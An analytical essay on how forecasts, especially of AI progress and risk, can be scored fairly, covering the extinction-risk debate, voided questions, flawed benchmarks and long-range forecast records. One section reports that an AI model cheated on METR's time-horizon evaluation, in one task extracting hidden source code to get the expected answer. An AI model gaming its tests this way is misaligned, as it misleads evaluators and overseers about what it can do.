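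Questions in AI forecasting contests probably give largely overlapping evidence about a forecaster, because people who expect rapid progress tend to give higher forecasts on most of them. Organisers could reduce this overlap by spreading questions over several years and including some where people who expect rapid progress should give the lower number. Adding more benchmarks for the same year would help much less.

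### Judging a decision by its result

People often draw strong conclusions from a single outcome anyway. *Outcome bias* is the habit of judging a decision by its result, even when we know everything the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it.

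The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. The risk was 8% in both versions, so the result gave them no new information about how good the decision was.

The students saw both versions of each case, and many remembered their earlier answers, which probably made the effect look smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people who each saw only one version. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Even people who said the outcome shouldn't count rated the decision higher after a success, by about 0.64 standard deviations, with a wide interval of 0.21 to 1.08.

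Scoring forecasts against outcomes isn't itself outcome bias. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are useful evidence when we don't know what the decision-maker knew, or when we can learn the probabilities from a series of similar cases. The students knew that the risk was 8%, but nobody knows the true chance that a model will reach some benchmark score by December, so the result is some evidence about the forecast.

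How much a few outcomes tell us about forecasters depends on how far apart their forecasts were. Suppose one of two forecasters has the right probability, and we start out thinking each is equally likely to be right. If they said 70% and 60% and the event happens, the chance that the first is right rises only from 50% to 54%. If they said 95% and 5%, it rises to 95%. Unfortunately, people with very different views of AI's long-term future often give similar forecasts for next year, as the respondents to AI Digest's survey did.

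Looking only at dramatic outcomes is also misleading. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that if people check forecasts only after a disaster, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared the best possible forecast with an "extremist" forecast that was always 2.5 units higher. The extremist forecast's average error was about four times as large over all the outcomes (2.51 against 0.64), but smaller on roughly the highest 5% of them (1.16 against 1.35).

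The same thing can happen after an unexpected leap in AI. The people who predicted it may understand AI better than others, or they may predict a leap every year. To find out which, we also need their forecasts for years without a leap. Lerch and colleagues advise against selecting cases by what happened, but selecting them by what the forecaster said is fine, for example by checking every forecast that gave a probability below 1%.

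### The case against extinction forecasts

The statistical argument is applied most forcefully to forecasts of human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments acting on such forecasts, particularly by restricting AI development, because officials owe the public a justification and the forecasts don't provide one. They have no objection to the forecasts as an academic exercise.

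Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability can be justified by past cases or by a reliable theory. Both are available for asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physics gives a rough idea of how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. There is no comparable theory or good reference class for extinction from AI. People have tried using extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but they think none of these is informative about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

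The missing reference class also weakens a good track record as evidence for a forecast that has no past cases or theory behind it. If someone who had called many elections correctly announced that aliens would land within a year, the election record would be no reason to believe it. They argue that extinction from AI is similarly unlike anything on which forecasters have proved their skill.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that uniqueness is a matter of degree. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro would have been unprecedented but could still be compared with other failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. A poor reference class justifies a wide range of estimates, but it doesn't justify choosing a low estimate. A reader of their essay made a similar point, asking how they could be so unsure about the risk yet confident that restricting AI would probably increase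 it.

Their other main argument is that a forecaster can do well on everyday questions while greatly overestimating rare dangers, and that no scoring rule penalises this enough. They also think forecasters have a reason to overestimate. The logarithmic score penalises underestimates of rare events so heavily that a person with a wide range of estimates would do well to state one near the top.

A forecaster who thinks the chance of an event is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should state about 0.5% under any proper scoring rule. That is half the higher figure and about 5,000 times the lower one, but it is also the right probability to use in a decision, because it is the average of the two possibilities. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote that the rules reward stating the average, though they suggest that the median may be closer to what we mean by a true belief.

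### A hundred million forecasts?

A thought experiment with two forecasters, F and G, illustrates how hard it is to judge forecasts of very unlikely events. The events they forecast have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows each probability and states it. G also knows them but never states one below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance.

According to the paper, each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F, the better forecaster, to have a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the better Brier score. The paper concludes that if a forecaster systematically overestimates tail risks, "it is simply empirically undetectable".

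The footnote with the calculation gives orders of magnitude and leaves out constant factors. Including them gives about two billion and two trillion, so on their own assumptions Narayanan and Kapoor have, if anything, understated the difficulty. But they also assume that F and G forecast *different* events, which is why the numbers are so large. F might get unpredictable events and G easy ones, and that luck would hide the tiny difference in skill.

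Tournaments give everyone the same questions. F and G would give identical answers to 99% of them, so their scores on those questions would cancel exactly. Their scores would differ only on the other 1%, the events with a true chance below 1%. On these, F's average advantage under the logarithmic score is about 0.0025, and the variance of the gap between their scores is also about 0.0025.

Questions needed below 1% = 1.645² × 0.0025 ÷ 0.0025² ≈ 1,100

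Questions needed in total = 1,100 ÷ 0.01 = 110,000

The same method for the Brier score gives about 800 and 80,000.

| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for F and G (Narayanan and Kapoor) | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different for F and G, with constants included | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same for both | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same for both, all with a true chance below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

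The figures in the last two rows are slightly too low. Only five or six of those 1,100 unlikely events would happen, too few for the method's bell-curve approximation to be accurate. A more exact calculation gives nearly 1,400 for the logarithmic score.

Asking a thousand or so independent questions about rare events would be a large but not absurd project. Open Philanthropy's staff made more predictions than that about their grants, though few were about very unlikely events. G's mistake is also quite small, since the events below G's limit have an average chance of 0.5% and G says 1%.

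### Three hundred quiet questions

Larger mistakes are easier to find. Narayanan and Kapoor compare forecaster A, who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1%, with forecaster B, who puts it at one in a million. They point out that A could have the better overall record and still be wrong about rare events by orders of magnitude.

A forecaster can greatly overstate the chance of a rare event with little effect on their average score, especially under the Brier score. Saying 1% when the chance is one in a million adds an average penalty of 0.0001 per question, a hundredth of the penalty for saying 60% when the chance is 70%. Under the logarithmic score, the first error adds nearly half as much as the second (0.010 against 0.022). A sensible remedy is to score forecasts of rare events separately, so that results on everyday questions don't obscure errors on rare ones.

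Suppose A and B had given 1% and one in a million on each of 300 independent questions, and none of the events happened.

Chance of this if A is right = 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

Chance of this if B is right ≈ 99.97%

A record with none of the events would be about 20 times as likely if B is right as if A is right, which is good evidence against A. If just one event had happened, the evidence would overwhelmingly favor A, because each event is 10,000 times as likely on A's figures as on B's.

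There is some mathematical support for the claim that scoring rules are a poor way to evaluate the tails of a forecast. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove that two forecasts of a quantity, such as the height of a flood, can have almost the same expected score under a proper scoring rule while implying very different extremes. For example, mixing into a forecast a tiny weight on a second one that allows enormous floods changes the forecast of extremes but hardly changes the expected score.

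*Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) replies that the same trick works on ordinary properties of a forecast, such as its variance. On this view, the limit comes from the data, because no scoring rule can judge forecasts of outcomes beyond the range of the data. The calculations for yes-or-no questions fit this view better, because proper scores can detect errors about rare events, but only if there are enough comparable questions about them.

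No such set of outcomes exists for extinction from AI, because nobody can collect 300 independent cases in which a species built machines more capable than itself. Three hundred questions about bridge collapses or bank failures would show whether A exaggerates those risks, and perhaps rare risks in general, but they would be weak evidence about whether A exaggerates the risk from AI. Successive years without extinction wouldn't be a good substitute for independent cases, because the systems would change from year to year and the same mistaken assumption could affect every forecast.

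If AI kills everyone, there will also be nobody left to score the forecast and give A credit. Michael Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, quotes a comment that some Metaculus users have joked about giving low numbers on such questions because they won't get a score if everyone is dead. If forecasters can be scored only when humanity survives, their best strategy is to put the risk at zero whatever they believe, so the scoring rule is no longer proper.

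Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting another skilled group's forecasts, so they can be scored without waiting for outcomes. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it doesn't supply the missing cases.

### Hickman's reply

Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus but was giving her own views, answered the essay within weeks in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She doesn't dispute the sample-size calculation. She mainly argues that probabilities are useful even for events with no clear reference class, because people will make claims about those events anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and readers can't tell what probability "negligible" means.

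Putting forecasts in numbers also lets us see how people would respond to new evidence. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. In the example, an AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The worried person, who had given this an 80% chance, raises their estimate of extinction only to 10.2%, while the sceptic, who had given it 1%, raises theirs to one in a thousand.

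The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack and a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction if the attack happens already give a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original total. If anything, this mistake supports Hickman's argument, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said "extremely unlikely" before the attack and "very unlikely" after it.

Her example from real forecasting is weaker. Metaculus users gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while the press gave contradictory answers. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that a running probability can usefully combine conflicting reports, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because it is a single outcome and she chose it after the invasion.

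Hickman shows that extinction forecasts can be useful without being reliable, because they can reveal what people disagree about and what would change their minds. But stating a guess clearly doesn't make it reliable, and she gives no reason to trust 3% over 0.3%. That tenfold difference matters a great deal if a government wants to multiply the probability of extinction by billions of lives and spend accordingly. Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument about that use of the forecasts.

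Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in treating overestimates of tail risk as undetectable in general, because their largest numbers depend on giving the two forecasters different questions. The lack of a track record doesn't favour low estimates either, since nobody has shown skill at predicting that AI *won't* cause extinction. They also say that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a reasonable political principle about who must justify a policy, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is.

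Both sides think forecasts on nearer questions are worth scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who has predicted AI milestones well is more likely to predict the next ones well. Hickman goes further and thinks people who are repeatedly surprised by the pace of AI deserve less trust when they dismiss its dangers.

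## Can a forecast be scored when its terms shift, its condition fails or it changes events?

Even near-term AI forecasts can be hard to score fairly. There are few outcomes to check them against, and a company may stop publishing the rating that a question depends on. Forecasters may also grade their own work. A forecast may assume a policy that nobody adopts, or lead people to act in ways that change the outcome.

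### When a measure disappears

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion from the risks it rates. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would handle persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning.

AI Digest's survey asked whether OpenAI would rate a model high or above for persuasion, and the median forecast was 40%. OpenAI then dropped the category, so the organisers voided the question. They could reasonably have resolved it as "no" instead, because OpenAI had reported no such rating by then. Their choice affects the overall verdict on the forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings.

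| Persuasion question | Questions scored | Mean Brier score of the median forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Void | 3 | 0.26 |
| Resolves "no" | 4 | 0.23 |
| Resolves "yes" | 4 | 0.28 |

The median forecasts lose to the 50% rule, which scores 0.25, if the question is void and beat it if the answer is "no".

Voiding questions partway through a year can also bias the ones that remain. Binksmith and colleagues point out that the cybersecurity and autonomy questions had already resolved "yes" before OpenAI changed its framework. A question could not resolve "no" until the end of December. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to each of 100 such questions, and 60 would resolve "yes" by the end of the year, 30 of them before the rules change. If the organisers void every question still open, only those 30 remain, and the forecaster looks far too cautious despite being well calibrated.

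The remedy is to write a fallback rule before anyone makes a forecast. For a question about what OpenAI will report, the rule could use the last published rating. This is simple, but respondents would partly be forecasting whether OpenAI will drop the category. For a question about how dangerous OpenAI's models are, a panel could judge whether any model met the old definition, though the panel might lack the necessary tests.

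### When a score changes its meaning

A benchmark's scores can also become harder to interpret while its name stays the same. The survey's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but the best score was 80.9%. Epoch AI's author doubted that flawed problems explained the gap, because earlier analyses had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

OpenAI then audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems (about 82) had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

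82 ÷ 500 ≈ 16%

A system that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only about 84%, which is below the median forecast. Respondents may have misjudged the benchmark more than they misjudged AI. But 84% can't be a strict limit, since models had between them passed 87% of the problems. The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which could have helped them produce the particular solutions the tests accept.

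The forecast was about the published score, so 80.9% should stand as the outcome. Changing the outcome afterwards would let graders improve the results of whichever forecasts they liked. They can record the flaw beside the score, so readers don't treat the forecast's error as a measure of how badly people misjudged AI.

Freezing the wording prevents some of these problems. Binksmith and colleagues tied their Cybench question to the 40 tasks in the original paper, in case the benchmark's owners replaced any. Anthropic ran only 39 of them, and its model solved 32, as Cotra notes on Planned Obsolescence. The missing task hardly matters, because the full score would have been either 80% or 82.5%. The RE-Bench result is less certain, because the question specified seven tasks and the score of 1.13 covers only five. If the model had averaged 0.5 on the other two, the overall score would have been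 0.95.

Fixing the wording of a forecast question doesn't help if a company has already seen the benchmark's answers. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only when OpenAI announced o3's score. Access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a question about the benchmark would be safer if it counted only problems OpenAI had not seen.

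### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a 50% success rate. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

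| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The highest horizon is about 4.6 doublings above the lowest. If horizons double every seven months, as they did on average from 2019 to early 2025, the choice of how to treat cheating matters as much as more than two and a half years of progress.

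Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of 2026 was 24 hours. If GPT-5.6 Sol held the record then, her forecast would be about twice the measured horizon under the standard rule, a third of the horizon if METR discarded the cheating attempts, and less than a tenth if METR counted them as successes. Another model may well hold the record by then.

A question can avoid this by naming METR's standard method in advance. The forecast can then be scored, although the result may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating.

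Organisers should also decide what happens if a horizon is too long to measure. If they void the question, they discard the cases in which progress was fastest. Cotra's forecast sensibly treats "too long to measure" as a possible outcome. She put her 80th percentile there and guessed that the true figure would be around 40 hours.

### Costa's audit

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines how well public data can support forecasts that extrapolate from computing power or test scores. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, only seven of which have both an estimate of the computing power used to train them and a METR time horizon at 50% success.

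Which figure is missing depends largely on whether a system is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it, or closed. All 35 open-weight systems have an estimate of training compute, but none has a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a time horizon but 19 lack a compute estimate, including every closed system from 2026 in the sample. Anyone checking a forecast of how computing power affects time horizons therefore has almost no data on the newest models.

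Costa also finds that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%, come from METR's time-horizon programme. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative, all 52 results could be misleading in the same way. But the percentage depends on how Costa counted. Each of the 26 systems has one horizon at 50% success and another at 80%, which would account for all 52 results. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58%.

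The audit also shows how hard it is to convert a forecast to a new version of a test. Costa compares seven systems that METR measured on both the old and new versions of its task suite. When the horizon doubles on the old version, it grows by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, so an eightfold rise becomes about twelvefold. Multiplying an old forecast by a fixed number would not convert it correctly. But with so few systems, the data are also consistent with horizons growing by almost the same factor on both versions. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference in this relationship would take about 31 systems measured on both versions.

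This is a preprint by one author. Costa chose the systems rather than using a complete list, so the percentages describe only this sample. The missing compute estimates are the stronger finding, because anyone can check whether a company has published a figure or Epoch AI has estimated one. Costa recommends that forecasts specify the test version, the software around the model, the computing budget it may use and a fixed plan for scoring the forecast if the test changes.

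### Forecasters who grade themselves

Forecasters often grade their own predictions, as happened with AI 2027. They know best what they meant, but they also benefit most from a generous reading. Suppose a person with no skill makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and 30 turn out to be ambiguous. About 35 of the other 70 will be right by chance. The person's accuracy is then about 65% if every ambiguous case counts as right and 35% if every one counts as wrong. Publishing both figures would show how much the score depends on the grader.

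Cotra's revenue forecast shows how tempting it can be to interpret a forecast generously. She forecast $17 billion for 2025, little more than half the actual annualised figure. She first thought she had misread the question as asking for total revenue for the year, which was very close to $17 billion. On that reading, her worst forecast would have been an excellent one. She rejected this explanation after realising that she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure, which was annualised. Nobody else could have known this, so a short note on her method, written at the time, would have been useful evidence.

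Some of her predictions for 2026 also depend on her own taste. One is that AI won't be able to make a short film that she finds hard to tell apart from films shown at festivals. A fairer test would be to show several viewers a mix of AI and festival films and have them guess which are which.

People can also improve their record by choosing easy questions, where they can get low Brier scores without much skill. To compare them fairly, we therefore have to look at other people's forecasts on the same questions. Publicising only the successes is worse, because a person who makes 20 predictions by tossing a coin will get about ten right and could truthfully report those without mentioning the rest.

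The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes its misses as well as its hits. It predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off in 2025, and graded this as a miss because investment rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. It graded as a hit its prediction that Nvidia's challengers would fail to make "any meaningful dent" in the company's market position. This was close to a forecast of no change, and the graders had to decide what counted as "meaningful". Because the only grades are "hit", "partial" and "miss", a safe prediction earns as much credit as a bold one.

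In a better system, forecasters would give someone else a copy of every prediction, with its exact wording, date and probability, before the outcome is known. Graders with no stake in the result would judge the outcomes, ideally without knowing who made each forecast. Each forecaster would then publish the full list, including void and unresolved questions.

Independent graders may still rely on the companies they assess. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its post. METR says it didn't change its conclusions in response to their review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

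### When the assumptions were wrong

A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if a stated condition holds. Climate scientists have long dealt with conditions that fail, because their projections of warming depend on future emissions. A model may describe the atmosphere well and still predict the wrong temperature because the economy grew more slowly than the modelers assumed.

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 in two ways. It first compared the warming in each projection with the observed warming, and counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent, four predicted too much warming, and three predicted too little.

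They then allowed for wrong assumptions about emissions without rerunning the old models with the correct figures. They calculated how much warming each projection implied for a given amount of *forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, and compared this with the observed relationship.

Implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

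The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the result is the warming that a doubling would bring. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

| | Consistent after allowing for forcing | Inconsistent after allowing for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent as published | 9 | 1 |
| Inconsistent as published | 5 | 2 |

The best-known of the five that passed only the second test is Scenario B, which James Hansen thought perhaps the most plausible of the three scenarios in his 1988 paper. It predicted about 54% more warming than occurred and assumed that forcing would rise 27% faster than it did, mainly because it overestimated methane and halocarbons (a group of industrial gases).

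1.54 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.21

The model gave about 21% too much warming for a given amount of forcing, which is within the uncertainty of the comparison. Wrong inputs explain somewhat more than half of the original error.

By contrast, a 1970 projection by J. M. Mitchell matched the observed temperatures well but failed once Hausfather and colleagues allowed for forcing. The model left out the time oceans take to absorb heat, which made it warm too quickly, and greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. These errors largely cancelled out. Checking only the final temperature would have overrated Mitchell's model and underrated Hansen's.

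Allowing for forcing let several more projections pass but did not raise the average skill score, which was 0.69 on both tests with "no change" as the baseline. The 17 projections are also not independent, since five come from two papers by Hansen and colleagues. The method assumes that warming rises in proportion to forcing, which works poorly when the assumed emissions were very different from the real ones.

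### The same check for AI

To check an AI forecast this way, we need the rule that connects its inputs to its result. Suppose a forecaster thinks the time horizon doubles whenever training compute triples. They expect compute to rise 27-fold, or three triplings, so they predict the horizon will go from one hour to eight. If compute rises only ninefold, the rule gives four hours.

If the measured horizon is four hours, the published forecast was wrong but the rule was right. If it is eight hours, the forecast matches the result, but the forecaster was lucky, like Mitchell, because the rule predicted only four hours from this much compute.

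This check needs the actual compute figures, which Costa found missing for most closed systems. Companies could share these figures confidentially with an independent grader. AI 2027 is easier to examine because its authors estimated that computing power was mostly on schedule. Wrong compute inputs therefore can't explain much of its error on SWE-bench Verified.

Forecasts with conditions about policy are harder to score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 skilled generalists estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They gave separate estimates for different AI capabilities and safety measures. At most one combination will match what happens in 2028, so the estimates for the others can never be checked against an outcome.

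Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a serious AI incident if a licensing law passes and 30% if it doesn't. The law passes and no incident occurs. The 10% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01, but the 30% forecast can't be scored, and neither can the claim that the law cuts the risk by 20 percentage points. Another forecaster who thought the law useless and gave 10% in both cases would get the same score.

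Sarma and colleagues want more conditional questions because officials can't tell from a bare probability whether their actions would change it. That is a good reason to ask such questions, but the forecasts are more useful if forecasters break them into steps. For export controls on AI chips, a forecaster could estimate how much the controls would reduce a country's computing power and, separately, how its best model's score depends on computing power. If the government never introduces the controls, nobody can score the first estimate, but they can still check the second. If it does introduce them, judging their effect still requires an estimate of what would have happened without them.

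### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

A *self-fulfilling* forecast makes the predicted event more likely, and a *self-defeating* forecast makes it less likely. Moore's law is an example of a self-fulfilling forecast. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at regular intervals. The semiconductor industry then used the trend to plan research and investment, and companies feared falling behind. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

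Forecasts of rapid AI progress could work the same way by attracting money and researchers. They still deserve a good score if they come true, because the score measures accuracy. But a forecaster whose prediction became an industry's target hasn't shown the same skill as one whose prediction nobody acted on, and may do worse on questions they can't influence. This matters most for the heads of AI companies, whose forecasts about their own products are partly plans, and probably very little for several hundred survey respondents guessing a benchmark score.

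A company that sets out to meet a forecast can also distort the measure used to score it. Engineers working towards a predicted test score may reach it by improving performance on that test alone. It would help to score some forecasts that stayed sealed until the outcome was known, and some on tests whose scores nobody was trying to raise, to tell whether forecasters predicted an outcome or influenced it.

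### Warnings that people heed

Self-defeating forecasts create a worse problem for scoring. Suppose a government will act if a respected forecaster puts the chance of a serious AI incident at 30% or more, and the true chance is 60% without action and 5% with it. Any published forecast of 30% or more would lower the chance to 5%, and any lower forecast would leave it at 60%, so no published forecast could match the true chance.

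The Brier score isn't proper here, meaning that it doesn't reward the forecaster for publishing what they believe. They put the chance of an incident at 60% if the government doesn't act and 5% if it does. Their best (lowest) expected score, 0.11, comes from publishing 30%, which is just high enough to make the government act. A forecast just below 30% has an expected score of about 0.33, because the government doesn't act and the incident is likely. The remedy is to publish both conditional forecasts, though only one of them can be scored.

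A warning that didn't come true can still be assessed if there is other evidence that the danger was real. In the 1970s chemists warned that halocarbons would damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit them. The worst damage never occurred, but scientists could measure the chemical reactions and the ozone already lost. Halocarbons also affect how Hansen's climate projection is scored. Adjusting the projection for actual forcing avoids blaming the climate model when emissions were lower than projected.

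With AI, the equivalent is to test a model without its safeguards. In early 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its framework requires safeguards before the company releases a model with a high level of capability. If no attack follows, we can't tell from this alone whether the safeguards worked or the danger was exaggerated. Testing a version without safeguards would show whether the model had the predicted ability, but not whether anyone would have used it for an attack.

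A warning can't be proved wrong if its author would count a disaster as proof that they were right and no disaster as proof that people listened. For example, someone might say that AI will cause mass unemployment by 2030 unless governments "take the problem seriously". Governments will have held hearings and commissioned reports by then, so if mass unemployment hasn't happened, the author can claim that the warning worked, however little anyone did. Critics can make the opposite mistake by calling a warning false after governments spent heavily to prevent the harm. To avoid both mistakes, the author would need to say before 2030 which measures would be enough to prevent mass unemployment, and that hearings and reports would not be.

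## What do old long-range forecasts show about looking decades ahead?

Nobody can yet score forecasts of AI's effect on employment by 2040, but the dates of many older long-range forecasts, meaning forecasts about events at least ten years ahead, have passed. A good record in other fields would be some reason to listen to today's AI forecasters. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, studied the record of past long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy and found it difficult to learn much of value from it.

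### Why the record is hard to use

Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" to come into use between 1971 and 1991. As the internet grew, this came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked with a measurement alone.

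Even a precise forecast may be hard to check for lack of good data. For example, a 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. Researchers whom Muehlhauser commissioned to check such forecasts found two sources of population data that disagreed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so we usually can't check their calibration. A hit rate doesn't mean much without a baseline. For example, the economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, but he mostly takes the safe side against people with extreme views. To judge how hard an old forecast was, we would want a poll from the same year or a simple extrapolation of the trend to compare it with, but these seldom exist. Tetlock's political questions avoid most of these problems, but few of his ten-year forecasts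 had come due when he published his results in 2005.

As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard. Because the studies seldom had several people or methods answer the same questions, even a good result would not show which method to copy.

Missing probabilities are a more serious defect than vagueness, because a grader cannot recover a probability that the forecaster never stated. A grader can discard vague forecasts and score the rest, though the rest may be unusually cautious or dull.

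### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

Readers can sometimes infer a probability from a forecast's wording. In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts rate each prediction from 1 to 5, where 1 meant "Bingo", 2 "Okay", 3 "Not Yet" and 5 "What?". A prediction counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports that about 45% were accurate. The best-rated predictions included the pervasive use of computers in business, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

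Albright's rule is strict enough that a prediction fails if seven experts rate it "Okay" and one rates it "Not Yet", since the average is then 2.125. But the list also includes predictions that almost any year would satisfy, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. This could mean that they expected at least 90 of the innovations to happen, or only that they thought at least 90 had a good chance. Muehlhauser settles on the first reading with the help of the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described those as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which implies probabilities from about 17% to 83%. If the innovations on the second list were less likely than those on the first, they must have given every innovation on the first a probability above 83%.

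We can put a score on both readings by supposing that they gave every innovation the same probability.

Brier score at 90% = 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45

Brier score at 65% = 0.45 × 0.35² + 0.55 × 0.65² ≈ 0.29

Both scores are worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. They could object that they never meant to predict anything, since they say in their preface that they are not trying to predict "any particular aspect of the future". Muehlhauser thinks this applies to the book's broad scenarios but not to its list of inventions, which seems fair given how they introduced the list.

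### Three science-fiction writers

The same 45% can support a more cheerful conclusion. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky argues that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident but could still say interesting things about the future that had a reasonable chance of being right. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and had argued that AI could make this century the most important in history. Critics replied that people are bad at predicting the distant future, so he asked the consultancy Arb Research to check the forecasts of some people who had tried.

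He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction. That reputation rests on their stories, so he was not picking them because their predictions came true. Arb collected about a third of their nonfiction, extracted the predictions and graded each as right, wrong, or ambiguous/near miss. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

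| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ignoring ambiguous cases | Share right, counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky rates Asimov's forecasts as impressive, Clarke's as solid and Heinlein's as bad, and calls the overall record "fine".

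This verdict depends on how hard the predictions were. Arb rated difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prediction that was "prescient, no trend to go off". Heinlein got only one of 17 difficult predictions right. Clarke did better on difficult predictions (14 of 24) than on the rest (115 of 253), which could easily be chance but could also be hindsight. The graders knew what had happened, and "prescient" usually describes predictions that came true, so they may have rated a correct guess as bolder than an equally bold one that failed. Karnofsky disagreed when Arb lowered the difficulty of Clarke's prediction that satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth.

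Most of the predictions also had no date, so Arb filled in the same author's average. A prediction that something will happen "one day" is much easier to get right than one with a deadline.

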